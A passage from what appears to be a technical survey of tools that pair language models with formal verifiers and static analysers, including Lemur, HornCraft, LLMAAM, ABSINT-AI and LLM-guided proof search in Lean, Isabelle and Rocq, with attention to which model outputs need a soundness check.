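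Success 2 needs one more step. The last goal implies the one before it, the verifier has shown that the last goal's negation also implies it, and stability guarantees that every run falls under one of these two cases. For Fail, a violation that the verifier finds under an assumption is also a violation without it, by the same argument as for Quokka. The proof assumes nothing about the model except that it returns properties.

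### Restrictions that make the search end

The rules alone allow a search to go on forever. The model might keep proposing properties that are false or useless. The trail might also grow without limit if each proposal is a false property that implies the current goal, because the verifier would confirm each implication and the false property would become the next goal.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm prevents the first problem by trying at most k proposals for each goal. It prevents the second by requiring every subgoal to be on an earlier line of the program than the goal it supports. Line numbers cannot decrease forever, so the trail has a maximum length and the search must end. If the search ends without a proof or a violation, the algorithm returns the verdict "unknown".

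The restriction on lines rules out some proofs. The proof of an invariant at a loop header cannot use a second invariant at the same header as a separate subgoal, so the model must combine the two into one formula.

### A false subgoal, then a useful one

Wu and colleagues illustrate the rules with a program like this one, where x is an unsigned 32-bit integer:

```
1  x = 0
2  while true do
3      x = x + 4
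4      assert x ≠ 30
```

The assertion is true because x is always a multiple of 4, even after it wraps around, since 2³² is also a multiple of 4. Yet 19 of the 24 tools in the 2023 SV-COMP competition, including the overall winner, UAutomizer, failed on a similar program.

Suppose the verifier returns "unknown", and the model proposes two properties for the point just before line 3 runs: "x is even" and "x leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4". If Lemur tries the second property first, the derivation goes as follows, where "mod 4" means the remainder after division by 4.

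| Step | Rule | Assumption afterwards | Trail afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | none | x ≠ 30 |
| 1 | Propose | x mod 4 = 1 | x ≠ 30 |
| 2 | Decide | none | x ≠ 30, then x mod 4 = 1 |
| 3 | Backtrack | x mod 4 = 0 | x ≠ 30 |
| 4 | Decide | none | x ≠ 30, then x mod 4 = 0 |
| 5 | Success 1 | | Success |

The false subgoal passes step 2 because x is 0 on the first visit to line 3. The assumption stops the run there, so no run reaches the assertion. The subgoal then becomes the current goal, but the verifier cannot prove it because it is false. Lemur backtracks and asks the model again, and the model proposes that x is a multiple of 4. Adding 4 gives another multiple of 4, which cannot be 30, so Decide applies. The verifier then proves the new subgoal by induction, since x starts at 0 and each round preserves the property.

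If the assertion were x ≠ 28, it would fail in the seventh round, but steps 1 and 2 would be the same. Only the requirement to prove the subgoal afterwards prevents a false verdict.

Starting with "x is even" would have led to the same proof by another route. That property is true but too weak, because 30 is even, so Repair 1 would have prompted the model for a stronger one. Verifiers that build their own predicates tend to use the operators and values in the program, and this program contains no remainder operation. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 consistently proposed the right remainder.

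### The 2023 experiments and later tests

In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested Lemur on two sets of C programs. The first set contained 133 synthetic programs with one loop each, taken from Code2Inv, an earlier system that trained a neural network to propose invariants. The second contained 47 short programs from the SV-COMP competition that neither ESBMC nor UAutomizer had solved within 10 minutes. Lemur had 10 minutes per program on the first set and 15 on the second.

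| Tool (2023 results) | Synthetic set, 133 programs | Competition set, 47 programs |
|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | 68 | 1 |
| UAutomizer | not reported | 1 |
| Code2Inv, with one hour per program | 92 | not reported |
| Lemur with GPT-3.5 | 103 | 14 |
| Lemur with GPT-4 | 107 | 25 |

The choice of competition programs favours Lemur over ESBMC and UAutomizer, but the result does show that GPT-4's subgoals brought hard problems within a verifier's reach. Thirteen of the 25 solved programs had more than one loop. (Wei and colleagues' first comparison, described in the previous section, gave a lower count of 19.)

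With GPT-4, Lemur needed an average of 4.7 proposals per solved program on the synthetic set and 7.2 on the competition set. One synthetic program took 90. GPT-4 often miscounted lines, so Lemur inserted labelled markers and prompted it for an invariant at a marker. Lemur also sent each prompt several times and tried the most frequent proposals first.

One program adds up random bytes and asserts that the total is at least as large as the last byte. For this program, eight answers yielded six candidates. Two were false, including the claim that the total is never smaller than the number of bytes, which fails if a byte is zero. Another candidate, that the total is at most 255 times the number of bytes, was true and rules out an overflow.

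*Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) used Lemur's results on the synthetic set as a baseline for OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o1, which could make at most five proposals per program and had an SMT solver as checker. Newer models produce malformed output much less often. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), 27% of GPT-4's attempts at writing verification annotations contained syntax errors, compared with 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's.

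On harder programs, Lemur has improved with better models but has fallen behind simpler tools. In *Quokka*, Wei and colleagues ran Lemur with UAutomizer on their 866 problems. Within 60 seconds, Lemur solved 7 problems with GPT-4 and 13 with GPT-5.2 that UAutomizer alone did not. With 500 seconds, those numbers fell to 1 and 2. On Lemur's own competition set, where UAutomizer alone solved nothing in ten minutes, Lemur with GPT-5.2 solved 9 problems in 60 seconds and 20 in 500, while Quokka with the same model solved 20 in 60 seconds and 24 in 500.

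Haoze Wu, Lemur's first author, also worked on Quokka, so unfamiliarity with Lemur probably doesn't explain the difference. Lemur's wider choice of where to place an invariant doesn't seem to help. When Wei and colleagues gave Quokka the same choice, it solved 697 problems, down from 710.

### Is the subgoal a move or a guess?

Mitchell and Wang classify Lemur under heuristic oracles, while Bembenek (2025), in *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc*, classifies it as a guess-and-check loop. The rules of Lemur's calculus fit both descriptions.

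When Lemur needs a new subgoal, the Propose rule allows any property. The soundness theorem covers every sequence of permitted moves, so the model only chooses the next move, and a bad choice wastes time. Wu and colleagues call the model an oracle. But the chosen move contains a formula, such as "x mod 4 = 1", that may be false, and in that respect it is a guess that a checker accepts or rejects. Lemur relies on the formula for a verdict of Success only if the verifier proves it or, under Success 2, if the verifier also covers the case in which it is false.

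Lemur can be described as an oracle-guided system or as generate-and-check, and both descriptions imply the same risks because they require trust in the same three things. The first is that the rules are sound, which in generate-and-check terms means that a chain of proved implications establishes the original property. The second is that the software applies each rule only when its conditions hold, which means that it has the verifier check every link in the chain. The third is that the verifier is correct.

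Either form can be converted into the other. Suppose Lemur reaches Success 1 with the trail p, q₁, q₂. Three queries are enough to confirm the result: p assuming q₁, q₁ assuming q₂, and q₂ with no assumption. Anyone can rerun them without the model or any record of the failed attempts. Conversely, any generate-and-check tool becomes a system of moves if writing a candidate counts as a move and the tool may finish only after the check succeeds.

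The generate-and-check description is still more useful for Lemur, because it makes the need for a check obvious. A developer who took "heuristic oracle" to mean that subgoals need no proof might report success right after Decide and so accept the false assertion x ≠ 28. The choice in the background section between tracking ranges and tracking linear equations needs no check, because neither option is a statement that could be false.

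### Neurosymbolic transition systems

Bembenek objects that guess-and-check loops may fail to make progress. A model may repeat a refuted candidate despite the feedback, so the loop might never find a solution even when there are only finitely many possibilities. Lemur's restrictions guarantee that it terminates, but it may do so without finding an answer.

His alternative, the neurosymbolic transition system, starts from an ordinary symbolic algorithm, described as a set of states and permitted steps. It pairs each state with "intuition", meaning data for a neural network, which could be text. When several steps are possible, an operation called *infer* gets guidance from the model. After each step, another, *combine*, adds information about that step to the intuition.

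The combined system keeps the guarantees of the symbolic one because deleting the intuition from any of its runs leaves a run that the symbolic algorithm could have made alone. So if the symbolic algorithm reaches only correct conclusions, or always stops within k steps, the combined system does too. Mitchell and Wang likewise attribute the soundness of such systems to their symbolic part.

Guaranteeing that the search finds a solution if one exists requires more, since a bad model could steer it away from the solution forever. Bembenek proposes a fair search, which eventually explores every finite derivation and uses the model's advice only to decide the order. He sketches this for program synthesis, where the symbolic part lists all possible programs and tests each against a specification. The model guesses a program and a derivation for it, and the search looks there first. If the symbolic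 part contradicts the guess, the contradiction is added to the intuition and informs the next guess. The system thus includes guess-and-check, but the search continues even if every guess is wrong.

A fair version of Lemur would try every possible subgoal, giving priority to the model's proposals. It would eventually find any chain of subgoals that the verifier could check, but without Lemur's cap on proposals it might never stop when no such chain exists. Bembenek's paper is a proposal, and its only experiment was a small test in which ChatGPT produced successful derivations for a type-inference problem. It remains unknown whether a fair search would be fast enough in practice to recover from a bad guess.

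### Code through refinement laws

Program refinement applies the same idea to writing code. It starts with a specification, written x : [pre, post], which asks for code that changes x so that post holds at the end whenever pre held at the start. Refinement laws replace the specification with code, or with smaller specifications, in steps that preserve correctness. People have traditionally chosen these steps by hand. In *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement* (Cai, Hou and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 chose the law and wrote the accompanying code, while theorem provers checked the law's conditions.

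Their main example is a program that encloses the square root of N between two numbers x and y that differ by at most e. It must end with x² ≤ N < y² and y ≤ x + e, given that N is not negative and e is positive. The derivation takes these steps:

1. Sequential composition splits the task in two. The first part must establish x² ≤ N < y², and the second must bring x and y close together while keeping this true.
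2. Assignment solves the first part with x = 0 and y = N + 1. The prover has to confirm that 0 ≤ N < (N + 1)² whenever N ≥ 0. If the model had proposed y = N, the check would have failed, for example at N = 0.5, because 0.25 is less than 0.5.
3. Iteration turns the second part into a loop that runs while y > x + e.
4. Alternation splits the loop body into two cases, depending on whether the square of the midpoint of x and y exceeds N. Assignment then moves y to the midpoint in the first case and x in the second, and the prover checks both.

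This derivation uses the model in both ways. An assignment proposed by the model can be wrong, so it has to be checked. The model's choice of intermediate condition in a sequential composition needs no check, because the law allows any condition. But if the model chose the impossible condition "false", no terminating code could fulfil the first part, and the tool would have to backtrack.

An endless loop could satisfy a specification whose postcondition is "false", because the loop never reaches the point where "false" would have to hold. The iteration law therefore also requires evidence that the loop ends. If the tool has no proof of this, Cai and colleagues count the program as only partially correct, meaning its result is right if it finishes.

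In their 2024 experiment, 150 of 157 programs passed an extended set of tests. Without the refinement laws, GPT-4 produced 142 passing programs when given the same formal specifications plus descriptions in English. People had checked all the specifications, so the experiment did not depend on a model to state the tasks correctly.

The later system in *Automated Program Refinement* also learns new laws. Each new law adds a permitted move, so it must follow from the existing laws or have its own proof. The tool's installation page, *Refine4LLM*, lists the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) and four automatic provers. These provers are part of the trusted base unless Coq rechecks their proofs.

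### Certified shortcuts to a real error

Lemur's subgoals help prove that a property is true. Jiang (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving*, gives a similar soundness argument for HornCraft, a tool whose model also helps find violations. HornCraft works on constrained Horn clauses, a logical format into which many verifiers translate programs. For example, a clause might express the rule that if a program can reach a certain state, it can also reach the state one loop iteration later.

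In Jiang's main example, a loop violates its assertion only after 1,000 iterations. A counter p goes from 0 to 999 and then returns to 0, i counts the iterations, and x grows by 2 per iteration while p is below 500. The assertion fails when p returns to 0 with i and x both at 1,000. A solver that follows the loop one iteration at a time needs 1,000 steps to reach this violation. The model instead proposes two shortcuts of 500 iterations each. The first takes p from 0 to 500, adding 500 to i and 1,000 to x. The second takes p from 500 back to 0, adding 500 to i and leaving x unchanged. Once the solver has certified both shortcuts, it can reach the violation in two steps.

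A shortcut is valid only if the original program can make every jump it allows. To make this easier to check, the model must also supply a formula for the states in between. For a shortcut of two rounds in the first phase, the middle state is p + 1, i + 1 and x + 2. An SMT solver substitutes these expressions into the program's rules and searches for a jump that breaks them. If the shortcut added 4 to x for every starting value of p up to 499, the solver would reject it, because x stops growing after the first round when p starts at 499. HornCraft builds longer shortcuts from shorter ones that have already passed this check.

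Jiang proves that a certified shortcut is a logical consequence of the original clauses, so adding it cannot change whether a violation exists. Once a guessed shortcut passes the check, the tool can reuse it without checking it again. An empty shortcut passes the check but is harmless because it allows no jumps. In Lemur, the corresponding subgoal is "false", which implies every goal, and the problem appears only when Lemur later tries to prove it.

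HornCraft reached certified verdicts on 228 of 260 problems that the solver Spacer had not settled in 30 minutes. It found violations in 42 of them, compared with 22 when Jiang switched the shortcuts off.

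## LLMAAM and ABSINT-AI: letting a model choose how precise an analysis is

Lemur has to verify its subgoals because the model writes formulas that may be false. In LLMAAM and ABSINT-AI, the model only chooses how finely a static analyser tells values apart, like the choice between ranges and linear equations in the background section. Neither tool needs to check these choices, because every available option leads to a sound analysis. Both use abstract interpretation, a general theory of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977.

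### Running a program on sets of values

Abstract interpretation runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of single values. A simple description is an interval, such as [0, 10] for all integers from 0 to 10. Adding 1 to a variable in [0, 10] gives [1, 11], so one step of the analysis covers eleven possible steps of the real program. Eva, an analyser for C in the Frama-C toolset, works this way.

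Suppose one branch of a program leaves x in [1, 2] and the other leaves it in [8, 9]. Where the branches meet, the analyser merges the two intervals into [1, 9], the smallest interval that contains both. If the program then divides by x − 5, the analyser warns of a division by zero, although x is never 5.

The merged interval [1, 9] is less precise, but it still contains every value that either branch can produce, and all later steps start from it. So if the analyser finds no possible error after the merge, neither branch can cause one. However, merging can cause false alarms, because the interval may also include values that neither branch can produce.

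Loops need one more technique, because merging alone may never finish. In the background loop, which adds 1 to x and 2 to y while x is below 10, both variables start in [0, 0]. After one round, merging gives [0, 1] for x and [0, 2] for y. The upper bound of x stops at 10 because only values below 10 enter the loop body, but the upper bound of y keeps growing forever. Separate intervals do not record that y is twice x, so the analyser also considers a round that starts with x = 0 and y = 20, then one with x = 0 and y = 22, and so on.

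To finish, the analyser applies widening, which replaces a growing bound with infinity. This may also remove the upper bound on x, but another pass through the loop restores it to 10. The analysis ends with the ranges from the background section, x in [0, 10] and y at 0 or more.

### LLMAAM: choosing names for addresses

Wei, Zhang and Urban (2025) present LLMAAM as a proof of concept in *Hallucination-Resilient LLM-Driven Sound and Tunable Static Analysis*. It analyses programs in a small language that, like Python or Scheme, lets them store functions in variables and pass them to other functions. To find out which code a call runs, the analyser must know which functions a variable may hold, so it tracks values and control flow together. It produces a graph in which each node is an abstract state and each edge is a possible step.

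A running program puts each new variable at a fresh memory address and also has to record where each unfinished call should return. A long run may need any number of addresses, but the analyser has a limited number of abstract ones, so it must sometimes reuse them. When it stores a value at an abstract address already in use, it keeps the old value as well, so the address holds a set. When it reads from the address, it follows each value in the set as a separate possibility.

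The analyser merges two values if their addresses have the same name and keeps them apart otherwise. Gilray and Might's *A Unified Approach to Polyvariance in Abstract Interpretations* uses this choice of name as the single setting that controls how much an analysis distinguishes between different uses of the same code. In LLMAAM, a language model chooses the names.

### An identity function called twice

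Wei, Zhang and Urban illustrate the effect with a short program, in which λz. z means a function that takes z and returns it.

```
let id = λz. z
let idid = λw. id(w)
let x = idid(1)
let y = idid(2)
x
```

Both `id` and `idid` return their argument unchanged. The program calls `idid` on 1 and then on 2, and its final result is x, which is 1.

The simplest policy, 0CFA, names a variable's address after the variable alone. Both calls then store their argument at the same address for w, so that address ends up holding {1, 2}. The same happens to z. A more detailed policy, 1CFA, adds the latest call to the name, so each call's w has its own address.

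This does not help with the return points. Suppose the analyser uses the expression it is about to evaluate as the return point's address. Both calls begin by evaluating `idid`, so their return points share an address. One continues by defining x and the other by defining y. When the call on 2 ends, the analyser follows both, and the first gives x the value 2.

*Pushdown Control-Flow Analysis for Free* (Gilray, Lyde and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem as calls polluting each other's return flows. Its solution, P4F, adds the environment (the record of which address each variable currently has) to the name of the return point. In the example, P4F needs 1CFA to work fully, because the environment is the same both times `idid` calls `id` unless w has a different address in each call.

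| Name of a variable's address | Name of a return point | States in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| variable (0CFA) | expression | 52 |
| variable and latest call (1CFA) | expression | 56 |
| variable (0CFA) | expression and environment (P4F) | 42 |
| variable and latest call (1CFA) | expression and environment (P4F) | 33 |
| the model's choice (LLMAAM) | the model's choice (LLMAAM) | 33 |

All five graphs cover the real run, so a smaller graph contains fewer impossible steps. The graphs with 33 states contain none. Adding the latest call without fixing the return points made the graph larger, from 52 states to 56, which shows why it is difficult to choose a policy by hand. The LLMAAM prototype represents every number as "some number", so it would not distinguish 1 from 2 under any policy, and the loss of precision appears as extra states and edges.

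### Why even random names are safe

To prove such an analyser sound, the designer usually fixes a map from real addresses to abstract ones in advance, then shows that every step of the analysis covers the corresponding real step.

This proof fails when the choice of address depends on the analysis itself. Might and Manolios, in *A posteriori soundness for non-deterministic abstract interpretations* (2009), consider a policy that always picks the address with the fewest values. If address A holds {0, 3} and address B holds {4}, the policy picks B, but if B holds {4, 5, 7} instead, it picks A. Both situations can describe the same state of the real program, so no map fixed in advance fits both. A language model is even less predictable because it may give different answers to the same question.

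Might and Manolios proved that the map can be built after the analysis has finished, so they call the result a posteriori soundness. The proof follows any real run of the program through the finished graph. Whenever the run allocates a new address, the graph has a matching edge, labelled with the abstract address that the policy picked at that point. The proof then maps the new address to that abstract address. For example, if a program allocates addresses 1, 2 and 3, and the policy picked A, B and B, the map sends 1 to A, and both 2 and 3 to B.

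A new entry cannot contradict an earlier one, because a freshly allocated address is not yet in the map. Once the map is complete, the graph represents every state and step of the real run. This holds for any sequence of choices, including random ones, so Might and Manolios conclude that "there are no unsound abstract allocation policies".

The theorem does place conditions on the rest of the analyser. The graph must be closed, meaning that it includes a successor for every step possible from any of its states. The analyser's rules must also cover the real step whichever abstract address the policy picks. For example, storing a value at a reused address must not erase the old value, which the program might still use. The rules are therefore part of the trusted base, as is the translation from the source language.

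Wei, Zhang and Urban also require the addresses to come from a finite set. If the model could choose a fresh address every time, the analyser would run the program step by step and might never stop. Might and Manolios's theorem does not mention finiteness, but it applies only to a closed graph, and a finite set of addresses guarantees that the analyser eventually produces such a graph. LLMAAM therefore fits the formula for heuristic oracles, with the possible addresses as the allowed choices.

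### What the model decides, and how well it does

LLMAAM's queries are about the analysis rather than directly about the program. Each contains the current abstract state as text, and the form of the answer depends on the type of query:

- For a variable, the model answers yes or no to whether the name should include the recent history of calls.
- For a return point, it answers five such questions. They cover the history, the current expression, the expression the analyser will evaluate next, that expression's environment, and the stored values.
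- For the history itself, it gives a number k, which is how many recent calls to keep.

The tool builds the name from these answers. The model also writes down its reasons, but a name cannot include them, so a false statement about the program in those reasons does no harm.

The code that reads k has to enforce a maximum, because Wei, Zhang and Urban define histories as bounded. A recursive function can call itself without limit, so a model that kept lengthening the history would make the set of names infinite. The analysis might then never finish, but it still could not return a false verdict.

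The LLMAAM paper tests its method on four very small programs with GPT-4o-mini, running it three times because the model's answers vary. The table gives the number of states in each graph. AAC is another published method for distinguishing return points, and SRC apparently names a return point after the expression that makes the call.

| Strategy | idid | kcfa2 | mj09 | loop2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
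| 0CFA + P4F | 42 | 307 | 303 | 110 |
| 0CFA + AAC | 33 | 203 | 179 | 110 |
| 0CFA + SRC | 42 | 246 | 647 | 149 |
| 1CFA + P4F | 33 | over 10 minutes | 1,437 | 108 |
| 1CFA + AAC | 33 | 336 | 331 | 108 |
| 1CFA + SRC | 42 | 12,189 | 6,849 | 108 |
| LLMAAM, run 1 | 33 | 133 | 199 | 108 |
| LLMAAM, run 2 | 33 | 153 | 268 | 108 |
| LLMAAM, run 3 | 33 | 272 | 281 | 108 |

Of the four programs, LLMAAM beats every fixed strategy only on kcfa2, and only in two of three runs. It ties with the best fixed strategies on idid and loop2, and on mj09 it is behind 0CFA with AAC in all three runs. These results are less favourable than Wei, Zhang and Urban's statement that LLMAAM outperforms the other strategies on three of the four programs.

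A better argument for LLMAAM is that it avoids very bad results. A user who picked 1CFA with SRC would get 12,189 states on kcfa2, while LLMAAM never produced more than 281 on any program. But 0CFA with AAC never produced more than 203, and it doesn't query a model. Wei, Zhang and Urban give no running times or query costs, and they leave tests on realistic programs to future work.

They also suggest that a model could make other decisions, such as variable packing, which means choosing the groups of variables whose relationships the analyser tracks. A poor grouping would only make the analysis less precise.

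Another suggestion is to have the model propose ranking functions, which prove that a loop ends, as 10 − x does for the background loop. Here the tool would have to check each proposal before using it, because the proposed quantity might not shrink in every round.

### ABSINT-AI: choosing how to group objects

ABSINT-AI applies the same principle to JavaScript objects. These live on the heap, the part of memory where a program creates data as it runs. A program can create any number of objects, so an analyser has to let one abstract object stand for many real ones. A common rule is one abstract object for each place in the code that creates objects, as in this example:

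```
function box(v) { return { value: v } }
let config = box({ port: 80 })
let cache = box(null)
send(config.value.port)
```

Both boxes come from the first line, so the analyser represents them with one abstract object whose `value` may be an object or null. Reading a property of null is an error in JavaScript, so the analyser warns about the last line. The warning is a false alarm, because `config.value` is never null. It would disappear if the analyser kept the two boxes separate.

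Keeping every object separate would make the analysis too slow or even endless, but it is hard to know where the distinction matters. A programmer might guess from the names that `config` and `cache` hold different kinds of data. Traditional analysers ignore such information, but *ABSINT-AI* (Wang, Pei and Solar-Lezama, 2025) proposes that a language model could use it. The tool lets the model choose an abstraction for each object, taking into account naming conventions and how the program accesses it.

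The ICML 2026 version, also called *ABSINT-AI*, describes the model as an agent that works through a bounded interface and "never directly manipulates program state". The analyser still computes which values each abstract object may contain. The model might make a poor choice and merge `config` with `cache`, which would bring back the false alarm, but it cannot remove null from the possible values of `cache.value`.

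This argument depends on what the interface lets the model do. Suppose the model could also state that an abstract object stands for exactly one real object. Analysers use such facts to replace the old value on assignment instead of adding the new value to the set of possible values. If the model were wrong, the analyser could erase a null that another real object still contained, and so miss an error. The statement would be an unchecked premise, even though it looks like another decision about precision.

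The ICML evaluation concerns this kind of error, in which reading an object's property may fail because the object is null or undefined. A compiler that can prove an access safe may remove the run-time check that guards it, so an unsound analysis could introduce failures into a working program. ABSINT-AI produced up to 34% fewer false alarms than traditional analyses with fixed heap abstractions. It also did 25% better than a version in which the model made its predictions without interacting with the analysis. That interaction requires repeated calls to the model, which fixed rules do not need.

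The 34% is the largest reduction in the comparison, not an average. Wang, Pei and Solar-Lezama first reported a reduction of up to 70%, in their workshop paper. Wang's MIT thesis, *AbsInt-AI* (2025), already gives the lower figure.

According to the same thesis, adaptive heap abstractions are rare in practice because they are complex and fragile. But they do not require a language model. In *JavaScript Pointer Analysis with Adaptive Heap Abstraction*, Xu and Møller (2026) sped up an analysis of 96 challenging programs by a factor of 2 on average and up to 17, with a negligible loss of precision. Their results are not directly comparable with ABSINT-AI's, because they aimed for speed and ABSINT-AI is meant to reduce false alarms.

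Whichever heap abstraction the model chooses, the guarantee covers only the parts of JavaScript that the underlying analyser handles correctly. Some analysers leave out `eval`, for example, because it runs text as code and the program may not assemble that text until run time. Such an analyser can miss an error in a program that uses `eval`.

### A model that writes the analyser's rules

LLMAAM and ABSINT-AI take the analyser's rules as given. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, have the model write the rules themselves, which can be wrong and therefore need a check. They work on analysers for neural networks, which try to prove, for instance, that small changes to an image cannot change how a network classifies it. Such an analyser needs a rule, called an abstract transformer, for each operation in the network. If f is the operation and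 F is the rule, then F is sound under this condition:

> For every input description z and every value x that z allows, F(z) allows f(x).

The ReLU operation replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged. A model might propose that the output always lies in [0, 1]. This is correct for inputs up to 1, but the input interval [1, 3] contains 2, for which the output is 2. A sound rule for an input interval [l, u] is [0, max(0, u)]. Soundness requires a rule to hold for infinitely many intervals, which tests on examples cannot establish, so Gu and colleagues use an SMT solver instead.

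They also measure how wrong a rejected rule is, to help the model improve it. One example is HardSigmoid, which is 0 up to x = −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 3, and then stays at 1. The analyser describes the output with a numeric interval and two straight lines, one that must stay above the curve and one below it.

Llama 4 Maverick proposed the same line as both the upper and the lower bound. For inputs from −4 to 4, this line is x/8 + 1/2, which gives 0.875 at x = 3, where the function is 1. The line is therefore 0.125 too low to be an upper bound there. Two separate lines, such as (x + 4)/7 above and (x + 3)/7 below, enclose the function on this interval.

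The tool computes a penalty score from such gaps at sampled points, then returns the least bad candidate to the model with a counterexample. Sampling could miss a violation, but the analysis remains sound because the tool accepts a rule only when the solver has proved it. The published version, *SAIL* (2026), adds a fallback. If the model runs out of attempts, the tool uses a crude rule known to be sound, such as an output between 0 and 1 for HardSigmoid.

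Writing a rule took between a few seconds and a few hours, and each rule works for any network that uses its operation. GPT-5's rules certified the same share of images as hand-written rules where those existed. For a network using HardTanh, for example, both certified 95%. GPT-5 also produced a sound rule for HardSigmoid, which had no hand-written rule of this type.

The solver could not handle two smoother operations, GELU and ELU, so Gu and colleagues checked those rules by hand. Their description of the GELU rule wrongly treats GELU as monotonic (a larger input never gives a smaller output), so it computes the numeric bounds from the two ends of the input interval. GELU falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 before it rises. For inputs from −2 to 0, the rule as described gives an output between about −0.05 and 0, but GELU(−1) is about −0.16.

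If the code follows this description, the rule is unsound, and so is the analysis that produced the reported certification rates of 94% to 100% for networks that use GELU. A solver that could handle the function would have returned a counterexample.

### A model that carries out the analysis itself

A model can also replace the analyser entirely and work out the intervals step by step in text. Mitchell, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Formally Reason as Abstract Interpreters for Program Analysis?* They took 22 C programs from the SV-COMP competition, translated them into a simpler language with a label at each program location, and asked four models to give an interval for every variable at every location. An answer was sound if the intervals contained every value the variables could take. If a variable can be 6 after a loop, [4, 10] is sound, while [8, 10] is not and could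 hide an error that occurs at 6.

The researchers tried two sets of instructions, one of which had the model work through the program statement by statement. With that set, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave sound intervals at every location in 20 of the 22 programs and GPT-4o in 13, while Llama 3.1 Nemotron and QwQ did worse.

The other instructions had the model first write equations relating the intervals at different locations, then solve them by repeated updating. Gemini wrote correct equations for all 22 programs but reached a fully sound answer for only 15. Evidently, it could set up the analysis more reliably than it could carry out a long series of updates.

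Some errors were harmless. In one program, Gemini applied the condition i ≤ 9 to the interval [0, 0] and got [0, 9], which is too large but still sound. In more serious errors, models failed to apply widening, carried out steps in the wrong order in nested loops, or gave final intervals that did not follow from their own steps. Mitchell and colleagues also tried the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on four programs with nested loops. Both solved three completely. On the fourth, which has six nested loops and 33 locations, o1 gave sound intervals at no more than 10 locations, and R1 at 8 or 31 depending on the instructions.

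These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes. But no theorem guarantees that an analyser of this kind stays sound when the model makes a mistake, so its soundness depends on the model at every step. Mitchell and colleagues detected the unsound intervals by running the verifier UAutomizer on each answer. A tool that used only the intervals UAutomizer confirmed would be generate-and-check, and its correctness would not depend on the model's written reasoning.

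## Machine-written proofs, and the false Collatz disproof that Lean accepted

Proof assistants also confirm untrusted work with a separate check, which every proof must pass before they accept it. They are programs for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to verify each step. The best known are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Specialists have used them to verify whole systems, such as the C compiler CompCert and seL4, the core of an operating system. The work is slow. *Baldur* (First and Ringer, 2023) puts the proof of CompCert at more than three times the length of the compiler's code.

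### How the kernel checks a proof

To prove in a proof assistant that y = 2x after any number of rounds of the background loop, a user enters a tactic, a command that replaces the current goal with zero, one or several new goals. The induction tactic leaves two, one for the start of the loop and one for each further round:

1. 0 = 2 · 0
2. If y = 2x, then y + 2 = 2(x + 1).

An arithmetic tactic proves both, and no goals remain.

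In Lean and Rocq, tactics build a proof term, a complete derivation in which every step applies a basic rule of the logic. The kernel checks that this term proves the stated theorem, regardless of how the term was produced. If a bug in the arithmetic tactic turned 2(x + 1) into 2x + 1, the resulting term would break a basic rule and the kernel would reject it. A tactic can therefore be a large and poorly tested program, or it can pass the goal to a language model.

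Isabelle offers similar protection without storing the whole derivation. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, traces Isabelle's design to Robin Milner, who created the programming language ML for building proof assistants. In this design, a theorem is a special type of data that only the kernel's functions can create. Each function applies one rule of inference, and other code can call the functions in any order.

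*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) explains that verifiers such as Dafny and Verus replace user-written proofs with an SMT solver. Their users normally have to trust the solver, which is a far larger program than a proof assistant's kernel.

### Checked steps and unchecked rankings

A proof-search program can use a model in both of the ways that the background section describes. At each goal, the model proposes several tactics and scores each one. The proposals are the generate step of generate-and-check, and the proof assistant checks each tactic by running it, which produces an error if the tactic does not apply.

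In this part, the model is a heuristic oracle, because its scores only determine what the program tries first. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to expanding a definition, 0.3 to arithmetic and 0.1 to induction, but only induction works. A best-first search, which always continues with the highest score, wastes time on the first two before it tries induction. Nothing checks the scores or needs to, because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of the search order.

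The choice of lemmas (theorems already proved) works the same way. A large project has too many to fit into a prompt, so tools select some. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier approaches. Rango ranks lemmas by the names they share with the current goal, while Cobblestone supplies those that come before the theorem in the same file. A poor selection cannot make a proof wrong, since the kernel checks every use of a lemma. But it can do more harm than a poor ordering, because if the tool shows the model only the top-ranked lemmas and leaves out the decisive one, the model has to find a harder proof or prove the missing lemma again.

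Searching one tactic at a time also works badly for long proofs, because mistakes accumulate and the scores can favour short paths. Zhou and colleagues cite a prover for seL4 that proved 77% of theorems on average, but only about 20% of the 393 theorems whose known proofs were longer than ten lines.

### From Baldur to proof agents

Baldur was an early attempt to avoid this search. First and Ringer, with two colleagues, trained the language model Minerva to write a whole Isabelle proof at once. It typically wrote 16 or 64 attempts per theorem, and Isabelle checked them all. The table shows the results on 6,336 theorems.

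| Tool | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Earlier search with a smaller model | 39.0% |
| Baldur, without repair | 47.9% |
| Thor, which combines a model, search and other automation | 57.0% |
| Ten differently trained Baldur models together | 58.0% |
| Baldur and Thor together | 65.7% |

One of the theorems states that if f(0) = 0 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), then applying f to a sum gives the same result as applying f to each term and then adding. The human proof treats finite and infinite sets separately because Isabelle defines a sum over an infinite set as 0. Baldur found a two-line proof with an induction rule that covers both cases. In another attempt, Baldur started an induction without separating the cases, and Isabelle reported that it could not find a suitable induction rule. A second model, trained to repair proofs, received such failed attempts with their error messages and raised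 the share of theorems proved by 1.5 percentage points.

Newer systems are agents, in which the model takes actions such as searching files, editing the proof and running the checker. When a proof fails, RAIN, an agent for Rocq, gives the model the error message along with the goal and assumptions at the point of failure. It temporarily skips the failed branch so the model can also see errors in later branches. Zhou and colleagues report that RAIN proved 90.3% of a sample of theorems from the CoqStoq benchmark and 95.8% of a sample from PnVRocqLib. It also proved over 90% of theorems from a project that appeared after the underlying model's release, so memorised proofs are unlikely to explain the results.

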